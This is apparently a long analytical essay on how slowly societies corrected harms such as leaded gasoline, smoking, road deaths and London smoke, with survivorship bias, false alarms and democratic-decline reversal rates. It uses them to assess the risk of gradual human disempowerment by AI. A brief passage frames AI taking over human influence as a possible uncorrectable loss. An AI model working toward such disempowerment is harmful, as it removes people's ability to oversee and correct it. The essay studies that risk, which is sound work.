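Several of these dates are rough. Massachusetts passed a law on guarding factory machinery in 1877, and Eastman's Pittsburgh inquiry supplied good evidence in 1910. The halving dates for work accidents and London's smoke are estimates based on an assumed steady fall between years with known figures. Road deaths per mile fell by about three quarters between 1923 and 1966, so the table covers only the later part of their decline. Road deaths per person took until 2008 to halve, and in 2021 they rose back above that level.

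The date for lead is also an estimate. Needleman and Gee report that refiners used 73% less lead in 1984 than in 1975. If blood lead kept falling about three quarters as fast as lead in gasoline, as it had in the late 1970s, it had fallen by about 54% by 1984.

City smoke is an outlier because its first warning came 176 years before England began registering deaths. In the other four cases, the total delay was 41 to 69 years. Researchers quickly found strong evidence against smoking, but the smoking rate then took 58 years to halve. With lead, most of the delay came before the evidence, because for forty years hardly anyone outside the industry studied the question.

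### Why "sufficient evidence" depends on hindsight

In 1922 the chemist Mansfield Clark told the Public Health Service that lead dust from exhaust would probably linger near the ground on busy streets. The Surgeon General asked General Motors whether it had considered the danger. Midgley replied that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect, but admitted that the company had no experimental data. An official reading both letters at the time would have seen two guesses. Because Clark turned out to be right, his letter now looks like reason enough to have stopped leaded gasoline.

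Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department, also a paid consultant to Ethyl, wrote privately in 1925 that he agreed with a colleague who wanted lead kept out of the human body. But he added that the same argument would apply to "the thousand and one other poisons and hazards" of modern life. Despite his financial interest, this was a fair point. Officials hear many warnings and can't know which ones will come true, whereas historians usually start with the ones that did.

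The measured delay can vary greatly with the starting date. Leaded gasoline took 59 years to correct counting from the 1925 conference, 19 from Patterson's 1965 article and 5 from Needleman's 1979 study. The table uses 1979 because, according to *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*, there was no convincing evidence before then that relatively low exposure reduced children's IQ. Yet EPA had already limited lead in 1973, so regulators evidently did not need evidence that strong.

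The starting date for smoking also depends on the source. According to IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, researchers reliably established the link with lung cancer during the 1950s. *Surveillance for Cancers Associated with Tobacco Use* instead emphasizes 1964, when the Surgeon General first classified smoking as a cause. Counting from 1964 would shorten the time between evidence and halving from 58 years to 44.

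### Estimates of the total harm

McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated that lead had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by about 824 million points in total, or an average of 2.6 points per person. They used blood samples that the national health survey took from 11,616 young children between 1976 and 2016, and grouped the children into seven bands by blood lead level. No such survey existed for 1940 to 1975, so they predicted the share of children in each band from the amount of leaded gasoline Americans used. They then multiplied the number of people in each band by the IQ loss that an international study had associated with that much lead. For example, if a million children were in a band centered on 12.5 micrograms per deciliter, and each microgram lowered IQ by 0.4 points, that band would add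 5 million points to the total.

The lead in the blood samples came from paint, pipes and food cans as well as gasoline. Some later work, including *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide*, nevertheless attributes the whole loss to gasoline. If gasoline supplied about half of the lead, as Schwartz and colleagues estimated for the late 1970s, removing gasoline lead alone would have avoided less than half of the loss, because the first few micrograms do the most damage. On the other hand, the total leaves out everyone born before 1940 and everyone who had died by 2015.

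The loss was very uneven. Americans born between 1966 and 1970 lost an average of 5.9 IQ points. In the late 1970s, Black children aged three to five averaged 20.8 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood, compared with 14.9 for white children. If a population's average IQ falls from 100 to 95, the share of people scoring below 70 roughly doubles, from 2.3% to 4.8%, yet the lead industry dismissed a five-point loss as small.

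The same researchers later applied their exposure estimates to mental health. *Contribution of childhood lead exposure to psychopathology in the US population* (McFarland, Reuben and Hauer, 2025) attributes 151 million additional mental disorders to lead by 2015. That is almost one for every two Americans, though one person can have several. This estimate is much less reliable than the one for IQ, because it assumes that the associations in earlier studies are causal and, as Popular Science's *Childhood leaded gasoline exposure damaged Americans' mental health* notes, extends the results of small studies to the whole country. The evidence in such studies can be thin. *Association of Childhood Lead Exposure With Adult Personality Traits* reports on 579 New Zealanders whose blood was tested for lead at age 11. Those with more than 10 micrograms scored about 2.3 points worse on a general measure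 of mental illness at age 38, after adjustment for other factors, but the margin of error just included zero.

Tobacco killed about 100 million people worldwide in the twentieth century, according to *Global Hazards of Tobacco and the Benefits of Smoking Cessation* (2015). Nearly 70% of them lived in high-income countries or the formerly socialist countries of Europe. Most countries lack detailed smoking histories, so researchers often use lung cancer deaths to measure past smoking, a method that Peto and his colleagues developed. Suppose lung cancer kills 10 in 100,000 people who have never smoked, 250 in 100,000 lifelong smokers and 130 in 100,000 people in the country as a whole. That is the rate the country would have if half its people were lifelong smokers. If smokers die of heart disease at twice the rate of people who have never smoked, smoking causes about a third of the country's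 heart disease deaths. *Estimates of global mortality attributable to smoking in 2000* (2003) used this method and estimated that smoking caused 4.83 million deaths that year, with a range of 3.94 to 5.93 million. A total for the whole century must be at least as uncertain.

Road deaths are much easier to add up. The journalist Christopher Jensen reports nearly 2.1 million in the United States from 1968 to 2015, and NHTSA's figures add about 390,000 from 2016 to 2025.

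Jensen also describes an estimate by the injury researcher Leon Robertson that safety policies prevented 5.8 million deaths between 1968 and 2015, almost ten times the government's figure for a similar period. An expert at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety considers this far too high, and a rough calculation supports him. Americans drove about 104 trillion miles in those years. At the 1966 death rate, about 5.7 million people would have died, only 3.6 million more than actually did. For the policies to have prevented 5.8 million deaths, the death rate without them would have had to average more than a third above its 1966 level.

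### What an earlier start might have saved

These totals are larger than the number of deaths caused by delay, because many people would have died even if reform had come sooner. For smoking in the United States, we can roughly estimate how many deaths delay caused. *Tobacco control and the reduction in smoking-related premature deaths* estimates that tobacco control averted 8.0 million of 25.7 million potential deaths from 1964 to 2012, or 31%, though the share had reached 48% by the last years of that period. If it had been 48% throughout, tobacco control would have averted 12.3 million deaths, or 4.3 million more.

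That figure is an upper-end illustration, because no policy adopted in 1964 could have averted 48% of smoking deaths immediately. Many of the smokers who died in the next few years had already smoked for decades. Tobacco control took about 44 years to reach 48%, so a campaign that reached it by 1964 would have had to begin around 1920, thirty years before Doll and Hill published their study.

A fairer comparison is with tobacco control that started in 1950 and worked at the same pace. The share of deaths averted rose by almost one percentage point a year, so a 14-year head start would have added about 13 points, or 3.4 million deaths averted. If the share could never have exceeded 48%, the gain would have been closer to 2.5 million. Either way, waiting from 1950 to 1964 probably led to millions of avoidable deaths, most of them long after 1964.

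Latency also affects which reforms help soonest. *Global Hazards of Tobacco and the Benefits of Smoking Cessation* estimates that halving tobacco consumption per adult worldwide by 2025 would have prevented 160 to 180 million deaths over the following few decades. Halving the share of children who become long-term smokers would have prevented only about 20 million in that time, because most of its benefits come later.

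### Harms that continue after exposure ends

Seat belts and machine guards protect people as soon as they are in use. Earlier deaths and disabilities are permanent, but these dangers leave nothing behind that could hurt more people later. The victims were mostly road users and workers in dangerous jobs, along with their families.

The harm from smoking is partly reversible. People who quit before 40 avoid about 90% of the additional risk of death from continuing to smoke. City smoke also did some lasting damage, since Hansell and colleagues found slightly higher death rates more than thirty years after people had breathed it. Londoners had very little choice about breathing that air, whereas smokers had at least some choice about their exposure, although many became addicted when they were young.

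The harm from lead lasts longest. Its effects on children's brains are mostly permanent, and the children were too young to have any say. An investigation in The Nation estimates that Americans burned 7 million tons of lead in gasoline during the twentieth century, most of which remains in soil, air, water and living things. American children's blood lead averages about 0.7 micrograms per deciliter, still more than 40 times the preindustrial level of 0.016 given in *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*.

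Delay also did lasting damage to the institutions and knowledge needed to replace lead. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticizing leaded gasoline, which it called "entirely safe". Ethyl would not let dealers distribute its additive if they used alcohol in other fuels. The Supreme Court ruled against Ethyl in 1940, but by then the plant that made Agrol, an alcohol blend sold at 2,000 service stations, had closed, partly because the fuel cost dealers an extra penny to handle. When Thomas Reed of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began studying alcohol fuel in 1974, he didn't know anyone had done so before. Drivers and taxpayers paid for the country to rediscover an alternative it had already tested.

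### The costs of acting early

Early action can have downsides too. People lose the benefits of the product, and some warnings turn out to be false. Banning cars in 1910 would have prevented millions of deaths, but hardly anyone thinks that would have justified a ban. Even a sensible safety measure can do harm if it is introduced before engineers understand it well, as when early air bags killed children.

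Suppose that banning an additive costs $100 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm if the warning about it is correct. The ban is worthwhile on average if the warning has more than a 10% chance of being correct. If a government acts on ten such warnings and two are correct, it spends $1 billion and prevents $2 billion of harm, but the other eight bans will look like mistakes. A false alarm therefore does not prove that acting was wrong, although the bans cost more than the harm they prevent if fewer than one in ten warnings are correct.

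The benefits of leaded gasoline were smaller than its makers claimed. Needleman and Gee's chapter describes government tests in 1933 in which a blend with 20% alcohol gave almost exactly the same power as leaded gasoline, though alcohol may have cost more. In 1973 the industry ran an advertisement claiming that removing lead would waste a million barrels of oil a day, when EPA's estimate was 30,000. Needleman also recalled a DuPont employee telling him over wine that the company had decided against spending $100 million to develop a safer additive because its economists expected gasoline sales to level off. This is one man's memory of a dinner, but it suggests that developing a substitute depended on money as much as on chemistry.

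Governments also had cheaper options than a ban, such as the further research that the 1925 committee recommended. One committee member also wanted to continue the search for alternatives, but the final report left that out. Waiting for better evidence is reasonable if somebody is collecting it. The Public Health Service wasn't, so the delay produced very little evidence.

### What "eventually corrected" can mean

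Reducing the rate of a harm does little for people who have already suffered it. Removing lead from gasoline was a great success for later generations, and an American child born today absorbs far less lead than one born in 1970. But the person born in 1970 still has the damage. McFarland and colleagues project that 43% of Americans alive in 2030 will have had more than 5 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood in early childhood. The total IQ loss will shrink to about 709 million points by then, mainly because the people affected are dying.

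A harm can also be corrected in one country while it grows elsewhere. Legal cigarette sales worldwide rose from 5.1 trillion in 1990 to 5.9 trillion in 2012, while smoking fell in the United States. *Global Hazards of Tobacco and the Benefits of Smoking Cessation* projects about a billion tobacco deaths this century, mostly in low- and middle-income countries. The recent fall in the share of adults who use tobacco may mean that forecast is too high, but the toll will almost certainly exceed the twentieth century's 100 million.

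Societies did reduce these harms, but usually four to seven decades after the first credible warning, so the record supports less confidence than the word "corrected" suggests. If a loss of human influence to AI became permanent sooner than that, a correction that took as long would come too late for later generations as well as for the people who lived through the delay.

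## Looking for slow harms that were not corrected

People cite road deaths, smoking, city smoke, work accidents and leaded gasoline because each fell so much. A list chosen that way has survivorship bias because it leaves out harms that were not corrected.

### Why five successes reveal little about the odds

Suppose rich countries faced 50 serious slow-onset harms in the twentieth century. A historian looking for encouraging examples would have 45 to choose from if those countries corrected 90% of the harms, and 20 if they corrected 40%. Five good examples would be easy to find either way, so finding them doesn't help show which rate is right.

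A random sample would be better evidence of how often slow harms are corrected. The chance that five harms drawn at random were all corrected is about 58% if the true rate of correction is 90%, and about 0.7% if it is 40%. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely, and then found that all five had been corrected, should be about 99% sure of the higher rate. If the five successes were hand-picked, the same person should stay at 50%.

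Choosing cases by their outcome also makes it hard to learn why they turned out well. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) describes how many scholars studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, whose economies grew quickly while their governments tightly controlled labor unions. They concluded that repressing labor helps a poor country grow. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 (free unions and legal strikes) to 4 (banned or wholly controlled unions, or severe violence against workers) and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. Among East Asian countries, repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. Across the developing world it accounted for 7%, and the relationship was slightly negative. The earlier studies had left out slow-growing countries, which repressed labor just as often.

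Geddes adds that such a simple test cannot disprove the theory. It does show that a feature the successes share may be just as common among the failures. Every corrected harm in the earlier sections had a regulator and was eventually counted reasonably well. Those features explain the corrections only if uncorrected harms tend to lack them.

### Five harms for the other list

The table shows whether five other slow harms meet the definition of a corrected harm. The figures come from the Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance Project, the American national health survey, UNICEF and the charity Pure Earth, the World Health Organization, and Canada's fisheries department.

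| Harm | Earlier figure | Recent figure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths caused by antibiotic-resistant bacteria, worldwide | 1.06 million (1990) | 1.14 million (2021) | Uncorrected |
| Road deaths, worldwide (92% of them in low- and middle-income countries) | 1.25 million (2010) | 1.19 million (2021) | Uncorrected in poorer countries |
| Cod off Newfoundland and Labrador | catch of about 810,000 tonnes (1968) | quota of 38,000 tonnes (2025) | Uncorrected |
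| Children with at least 5 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood | no reliable count | about 800 million (2020 estimate) | Partly corrected |
| PFAS, measured by one of them (PFOS) in Americans' blood | 30 micrograms per liter (1999–2000) | 4 micrograms per liter (2017–18) | Too early to call |

Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics as doctors and farmers use them. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned of this in 1945. Deaths from resistant bacteria have risen by about 8% since 1990 while the world's population has grown by half, so the death rate has fallen by more than a quarter. But much of that improvement came from preventing infections in small children, whose deaths from resistant bacteria fell by more than half. Among people over 70, such deaths rose by more than 80%. Total deaths are forecast to reach about 1.9 million a year by 2050. Reform has been slow even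 where it was fairly cheap. The European Union banned farmers from using antibiotics to fatten animals in 2006, 37 years after a British committee recommended restricting the practice.

People in low-income countries are about three times as likely to die on the roads as people in rich ones, although they own very few of the world's vehicles. Road deaths in Africa rose by 17% between 2010 and 2021. Seat belts, helmets and safer road designs already existed, so a lack of knowledge does not explain this failure.

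Canada regulated Newfoundland's cod fishery and tracked the size of the stock, but government scientists overestimated it, partly because they relied on the catches of trawlers, which could still find the remaining fish. Canada closed the fishery in 1992, which stopped nearly all the fishing at once and put about 30,000 people out of work. Even so, the cod failed to recover for three decades, and the commercial fishery did not reopen until 2024. The quota is still less than 5% of the peak catch.

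Lead is a more mixed case. The end of leaded gasoline must have helped children everywhere, but many still absorb lead from battery recycling, paint, cookware and spices. Correction can be quick when somebody finds the source. In Bangladesh, traders were brightening turmeric with a lead pigment. After researchers traced the contamination and officials began testing and fining sellers in 2019, the share of market samples containing lead fell from 47% to zero within two years.

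PFAS are thousands of synthetic chemicals that hardly break down. Manufacturers use them in products such as nonstick pans and firefighting foam. The harm from one of them, PFOS, might count as corrected, at least in the United States, because its main American maker agreed in 2000 to stop producing it and blood levels then fell by 86%. But manufacturers switched to related chemicals whose effects are less well known. EPA set drinking-water limits for six PFAS in 2024, then announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the limits for four of them.

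These five cases show that societies sometimes fail to correct slow harms for decades, even harms that experts have counted and understood. But the cases are hand-picked, as the five successes were, so the equal numbers don't mean that societies correct half of all slow harms.

### Late lessons and false alarms

The largest collections of such histories are the two volumes of *Late lessons from early warnings*, from 2001 and 2013, but they can't be used to estimate a rate either. For the second volume, the European Environment Agency chose topics on the advice of its editors, an advisory board, its scientific committee and an academy of environmental health specialists. It then asked people who had already studied a case extensively to write about it. Herbert Needleman, for example, co-wrote the chapter on lead after decades of fighting the lead industry. Choosing authors for their expertise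 is reasonable, and outside experts reviewed the chapters, but selecting cases this way does not produce a representative sample. The agency also describes the project as illustrating how damaging and costly the neglect of precaution can be.

Chapters in the first volume had to give the dates of early warnings and analyze how people used them, so a harm that officials dealt with promptly would have been a poor subject. The collection is therefore biased towards late action, but it does include harms that governments eventually acted on, such as lead in gasoline, sulfur dioxide and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

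The first volume includes no false alarms. Its editors asked industry representatives for cases in which precaution had proved unnecessary, but judged none suitable. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the Millennium Bug was among the possible cases for later study.

The second volume tried to fill this gap. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature and interviewed experts for claims that regulators had overreacted. They found 88 and checked each against scientific reviews. To count as a false alarm, a case had to involve actual regulation and later evidence giving at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk did not exist. Their list breaks down as follows:

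| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 |
| The claim ignored other risks from the same source | 7 |
| Reducing the risk could create another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

One of the four false alarms was the American swine flu program of 1976. After an outbreak at an army base, the government set out to vaccinate the whole population and reached about 40 million people. The epidemic never came, and the vaccine appeared to raise the risk of a rare nerve disease. The other three were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, delays in approving food irradiation, and a decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned. Only the saccharin and irradiation cases involved a suspected slow-onset harm.

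Hansen and Tickner conclude from their survey that false alarms are rare and fear of them is misplaced. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the survey's criteria could classify even nonexistent risks as real. He argues that it treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and uncertain statistical associations as known causes. A Scientific Alliance commentary published by Cambridge Network objects that a scare cannot count as a false alarm unless it leads to government regulation, however much harm it does. The commentary wrongly says that the survey treats the evidence on the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine as unsettled. The survey lists that scare as one that led to no regulation, and reports that large studies found no link with autism.

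Cox's objection is serious because the false-alarm rate depends heavily on the unsettled cases. Counting only real risks and false alarms, 4 of 32 alarms were false, or about 13%. If all 32 unsettled cases also proved harmless, the figure would be 36 of 64, or 56%. But most of the 88 cases came from a few writers who were looking for overreactions, so false alarms should be more common among these cases than among warnings in general. The survey is decent evidence that regulators are usually responding to something real, but it has no data on how often they correct it.

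### Democratic decline as a comparison

Estimating how often slow harms are corrected requires a list of cases compiled without regard to how they ended. Political scientists have built such a list for declines in democracy. These declines may also be the nearest comparison for gradual disempowerment, because people lose influence over those who govern them, and that loss weakens the institutions they would use to reverse it. The comparison is imperfect, since democratic declines usually have a leader whom opponents can identify and perhaps outvote.

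Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024), in *When Autocratization is Reversed*, use an index that rates each country's electoral democracy from 0 to 1. An episode of decline starts when the score drops by at least 0.01 in a year, and the total drop must reach at least 0.10. The episode ends when the score clearly turns upwards or barely changes for five years. Nord and colleagues call the episode reversed if a sustained rise of at least 0.10 begins within five years of its end.

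Argentina's score, for example, fell from 0.52 to 0.10 after a military coup in 1966, then rose to 0.57 by 1974, which counts as a full reversal. After the coup of 1930, it fell from 0.50 to 0.11 but recovered only to 0.28, so this reversal left the country much less democratic than before. In 93% of reversals, countries regained roughly their earlier level or surpassed it.

| Period | Finished declines | Reversed | Share of finished declines | Share if ongoing declines count as unreversed |
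|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–1994 | 158 | 66 | 42% | 42% |
| Mid-1990s to 2022 | 46 | 32 | 70% | 37% |
| Whole period | 204 | 98 | 48% | 40% |

The 70% for recent decades is probably too high, because a decline that reverses counts as finished immediately, while one that continues isn't counted until it ends. Forty declines were still under way in 2022. The recent rate is 37% if none of them reverses and 84% if all of them do. An update by Nord (2025) counts 102 reversals in 198 episodes up to 2023, or 52%.

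These totals include countries that were never democratic. For declines that began in democracies, the V-Dem Institute, which produces the index, reports that countries reversed 46% after democracy had broken down. In the last 30 years the figure was 42%.

Other features of the method bias the rate in both directions. Some countries recovered because of outside help, as when the Allies liberated much of Europe from German occupation. But the five-year limit excludes slower recoveries, including Argentina's return to democracy in 1983 after its most repressive dictatorship. The list also omits democracies that stopped trouble before it became a measurable decline. *How democracies prevail* (2021) finds that democracies have been good at this since 1900, though much less so since the Cold War. Kaufman (2025) points out that studies of collapse miss many more declines that stop short of it.

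Reversals tend to begin about five years after the decline starts, compared with the four to seven decades typical of the health harms, although the five-year limit accounts for some of the difference. People may notice a loss of political freedom sooner than a rise in lung cancer, and elections give them regular chances to act.

### Whether the recoveries last

Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) argue in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* that these figures are far too encouraging. Of 68 recoveries that returned a country to about its earlier level, 36 began and ended below 0.5, their threshold for democracy. They also checked whether countries that returned to democracy kept their new level for five years. They report that most did before 1994, but nearly 90% have failed to do so since.

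Their percentages do not quite match their counts. They list 21 recoveries after 1994, but five ended in the final year of the data and were too recent to judge. Of the other 16, two lasted, or about 13%. The test is also strict. A country fails if its score drops by more than 0.05, half of what Nord and colleagues require for a decline, so some of the 14 failures may be modest setbacks. But even the two successes, Mali and Malawi, stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

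Bianchi and colleagues explain this by arguing that a decline damages the institutions needed to reverse it. Sri Lanka's president Mahinda Rajapaksa weakened the courts and concentrated power in his own office before losing the 2015 election. His successor, Maithripala Sirisena, promised to limit the presidency, but Rajapaksa's loyalists still staffed many of the institutions that needed reform. In 2018 Sirisena dismissed the prime minister and appointed Rajapaksa instead. That move failed, but Rajapaksa's brother won the presidency the next year. New leaders also have a reason to keep the powers they inherit. In Zambia, Hakainde Hichilema won the 2021 election after promising democratic government, but his administration later obstructed opposition parties.

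The current trend is unfavorable. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) counts 44 countries where democracy was declining in 2025, compared with 12 in 2005. Only 18 were becoming more democratic, 10 of them after an earlier decline.

Losses of political influence, then, seem to be reversed around 40% to 50% of the time, which is too low to say that they will "probably" be reversed, and lasting recovery seems to be less common. Nobody has a comparable rate for slow harms to health, so we can't say whether societies correct those more often.

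### Harms that would leave no correction to record

A list of corrected harms leaves out any harm that permanently destroyed people's ability to see it or institutions' ability to act on it, because correction requires both. Even if such harms were common, every entry on the list would still describe a society that kept its ability to respond.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) makes a related argument about asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and other natural catastrophes. Scientists estimate the risk of these events from how often they have happened. But if one had permanently wiped out life on Earth, nobody would be alive to find evidence of it, so the paper argues that the record systematically understates how often catastrophes that destroy observers happen.

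Philosophers dispute this. Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that such histories are unobservable but denies that they bias estimates in this way. One reason for doubt is that survival is evidence of low risk. If a planet's risk of extinction is either 1% or 50% per century, then after ten centuries about 90% of the safer planets still have inhabitants, compared with about 0.1% of the dangerous ones. An inhabitant who initially thought the two risks equally likely might reasonably conclude that the planet is one of the safer ones.

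People could survive gradual disempowerment, even comfortably, and know that they had lost control, so we can be fairly confident that no worldwide loss of this kind has already happened. This is only weakly reassuring, because earlier societies had no technology that could replace human participation across an entire economy and government. Historians also know of many peoples who permanently lost their political institutions to conquest, often through records made by outsiders or descendants. These cases belong on the list of uncorrected losses, though they were often sudden.

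Because of the selection effect, even a long record of corrected harms is very weak evidence about a harm that would disable the people and institutions that would otherwise correct it. The selection effect is not evidence that such harms are likely, or that AI will cause one.

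## Working out which conditions allowed correction

If the corrected harms shared a condition that the uncorrected ones lacked, that condition would help predict whether a new harm would be corrected. The table scores the five corrected harms on nine candidate conditions. A *substitute* is a product, fuel or practice that delivers most of the benefit without the harm. A *correcting institution* is a body that can force a change, such as a regulator, court or legislature. *Reversibility* means that the harm largely stops once people remove its cause.

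| Condition | Work accidents | City smoke | Smoking | Road deaths | Leaded gasoline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable outcome | Yes: coroners recorded deaths | Yes: death registers revealed the 1952 toll | Yes: death records and smoking surveys | Yes: police reported fatal crashes | Partly: no national blood survey until 1976 |
| Identifiable victims | Yes: families knew who had died and how | No: bronchitis has other causes | No: nobody could prove what caused one person's cancer | Yes: every crash had named victims | No: most children had no symptoms |
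| Traceable cause | Yes: the machine was obvious, though people disputed the blame | Partly: clear in a smog, unclear on ordinary days | Yes: heavy smokers died of lung cancer at 24 times the usual rate | Yes: the crash was obvious, though the car's role was not | Partly: good evidence came only in the 1970s |
| Substitute | Yes: guarded machines did the same work | Yes: smokeless fuel kept the open fire | No: nothing close to a cigarette for decades | Yes: safer cars gave the same travel | Yes: refiners could raise octane without lead |
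| Weak or divided opposition | Yes: most employers expected to gain from compensation laws | Partly: coal-burning households had no organization, but they voted | No: the companies stayed united until 1996 | No: carmakers fought air bags for years | Partly: united for about 50 years, then split |
| Allies who gain from reform | Yes: insurers sold more policies | Partly: refunds covered most of a household's costs | Yes: treasuries collected more tax | Yes: insurers would pay fewer claims | Yes: carmakers needed unleaded fuel |
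| Independent correcting institution | Partly: states passed laws, but mine inspectors long lacked power | Yes: Parliament and local councils | Yes: the Surgeon General, states and courts | Yes: a federal agency and the courts | Partly: EPA, but only from 1970 |
| Shocking event | Partly: explosions led to mining laws, not compensation laws | Yes: the smog of December 1952 | No: reports made news, but there was no disaster | No: a scandal at General Motors, but no disaster | No: the 1924 deaths led to no lasting limits |
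| Reversibility | Yes: guards work at once | Mostly: the air cleared, with some lasting damage | Partly: quitting early removes most of the risk | Yes: belts work at once | Partly: blood lead fell, but brain damage lasts |

Some of these scores are debatable. Anyone who fills in such a table knows how each case ended, so it is easy to mark a condition as present because a theory predicts it. The "No" entries are the most informative, because each one shows that a society can correct a harm without that condition.

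### Powerful opponents

Reformers succeeded on smoking, road deaths and leaded gasoline despite *concentrated opposition*, meaning resistance from a few organizations that each stood to lose a great deal. The heads of the largest American cigarette companies could meet in New York and agree on a joint campaign. Two Ford executives could take their complaint about air bags straight to President Nixon, and Ethyl and DuPont led the defense of lead additives. One common explanation for successful reform, that reformers faced no such opposition, is therefore false in these cases, though it is roughly true of London's smoke, which came largely from millions of household fires.

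Such opponents usually have an advantage. OpenStax's *Special Interest Politics* explains it with a hypothetical air pollution rule that would cost ten companies $8 million each and bring every American about $10 in benefits, or $3.4 billion altogether. The benefits are more than 40 times the costs, but each company has 800,000 times as much at stake as each citizen, so the companies will lobby much harder.

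The political scientist James Q. Wilson used this idea to distinguish four kinds of politics. DeLong (1982), in *Models of Regulation*, summarizes them in a review of a book that Wilson edited:

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics | Entrepreneurial politics |
| **Costs fall on many** | Client politics | Majoritarian politics |

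In client politics, a small group wins a favor, such as a subsidy, that costs everyone else too little to notice. In interest-group politics, two organized sides fight each other. The rule in the OpenStax example would involve entrepreneurial politics, in which somebody has to rouse a public whose members each have little reason to act. Ralph Nader did this for car safety in 1965. Alice Hamilton and Yandell Henderson tried to do the same for leaded gasoline in 1925 but failed.

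By 1982, refiners were divided over lead in gasoline. Large refiners wanted strict limits, while small ones wanted loose ones. Protecting children's health no longer required an unorganized public to defeat an organized industry, because part of the industry also wanted strict limits. Similarly, in car safety, insurers fought for air bags, and carmakers ended up campaigning for seat belt laws.

So division among industries, or an ally with money at stake, explains these successes better than a lack of concentrated opposition does. But earlier regulation often caused the division. General Motors needed unleaded gasoline because the Clean Air Act had led it to adopt catalytic converters. A modest rule aimed at another problem might therefore split an industry that might otherwise stay united for a long time.

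Allies can also distort a reform. DeLong cites a book by Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler, who call the Clean Air Act a "Multibillion-Dollar Bail-Out for High-Sulfur Coal Producers" in the subtitle. Because every new power plant had to have scrubbers, power companies had less reason to switch to cleaner coal.

Smoking is the main exception. The big cigarette companies stayed united for more than 40 years, until Liggett, one of the smaller ones, settled with several states in 1996 and admitted the next year that smoking causes cancer. The reformers' allies were mostly governments that wanted revenue or repayment of medical costs. After the evidence was sufficient, the smoking rate took 58 years to halve, longer than for any of the other harms. That fits the idea that division speeds up reform, though addiction would have slowed the decline anyway.

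Wilson's typology has limits as a predictor of who will win. DeLong reports the legal scholar Peter Schuck's objection that people often don't know in advance who will bear the costs or receive the benefits. In 1973, for example, nobody had shown that motorists would save more on repairs and fuel by switching from leaded gasoline than it would cost to refine gasoline without lead. DeLong also notes that Wilson himself doubted that any one theory could explain all regulation.

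### Victims whom nobody could name

It also seems plausible that people act when they can see who is suffering. In the late 1980s, strangers sent more than $700,000 to the family of Jessica McClure, a small child trapped in a well in Texas. The same money might have saved many more children if spent on preventive health care. Regulators can have a similar bias. According to DeLong's review, an official at the Food and Drug Administration would see it as a catastrophe if a drug they approved deformed babies, but not if patients died when an unapproved drug might have saved them.

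Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, tried to isolate this effect. An ordinary appeal that names a victim also reveals details such as age or sex, and donors may be responding to those. They therefore varied only whether the victim had already been chosen. In their laboratory experiment, 76 students started with $10 each in tokens. Half of each group lost theirs in a card draw, and the others could each give some of their money to one of the losers. Some givers drew the loser's number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it afterwards. Nobody learned who the numbers belonged to. Those who drew the number first gave an average of $3.42, compared with $2.12 for those who drew it afterwards.

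The second experiment used a real charity. The researchers paid 234 people in Pittsburgh $5 each to fill out a survey, then gave them a letter asking for money towards a house for a poor family. Every letter described the same four families, but said either that the charity had already chosen one or that it would choose later. People gave an average of $2.93 if the charity had chosen and $2.33 if it hadn't.

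Both differences barely reached statistical significance, and later work suggests that the effect is generally small. Across 41 results from 22 experiments, the average correlation between identifying a victim and helping was only 0.05. One of the largest experiments, with 12,802 people, found almost no effect. A reanalysis that corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results put the correlation at 0.002. However, *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that the reanalysis used a statistical method that pulls estimates towards zero, so this figure does not by itself show that there is no effect.

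Attempts to replicate later experiments have also failed. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, reported that teaching people about the bias made them give less to identifiable victims without giving more to statistical ones. The paper's entry in FORRT's replication database lists one attempt, by Maier and colleagues in 2024, which tested the same idea somewhat differently and found no identifiable victim effect. Another team tried to replicate a well-known 2005 experiment with 1,835 Americans and found that names and photographs of sick children made no difference to how much people said they would give. A large effect now looks unlikely, although none of this work directly repeats Small and Loewenstein's subtler test.

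These experiments measure gifts of a few dollars rather than support for laws, so history is better evidence here. Smoking, city smoke and leaded gasoline had mainly statistical victims, and societies corrected all three. The refinery workers who died in 1924 were identifiable victims of leaded gasoline, and their deaths led to a federal conference within seven months but no lasting limits. But correcting harms to statistical victims did require institutions that would accept evidence about populations. The 1976 ruling on lead let the EPA act on a risk without proof of harm, and the states that sued tobacco companies did not have to show which patients smoking had made ill.

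### Abrupt laws and gradual adjustment

Several of the decisive laws came suddenly, although the argument for confidence depends on societies having corrected these harms step by step. President Johnson signed two major road safety laws within six months of General Motors' apology to Nader. Parliament passed the Clean Air Act less than four years after the London smog. In 1985, the EPA ordered refiners to cut lead in gasoline by 90% in ten months.

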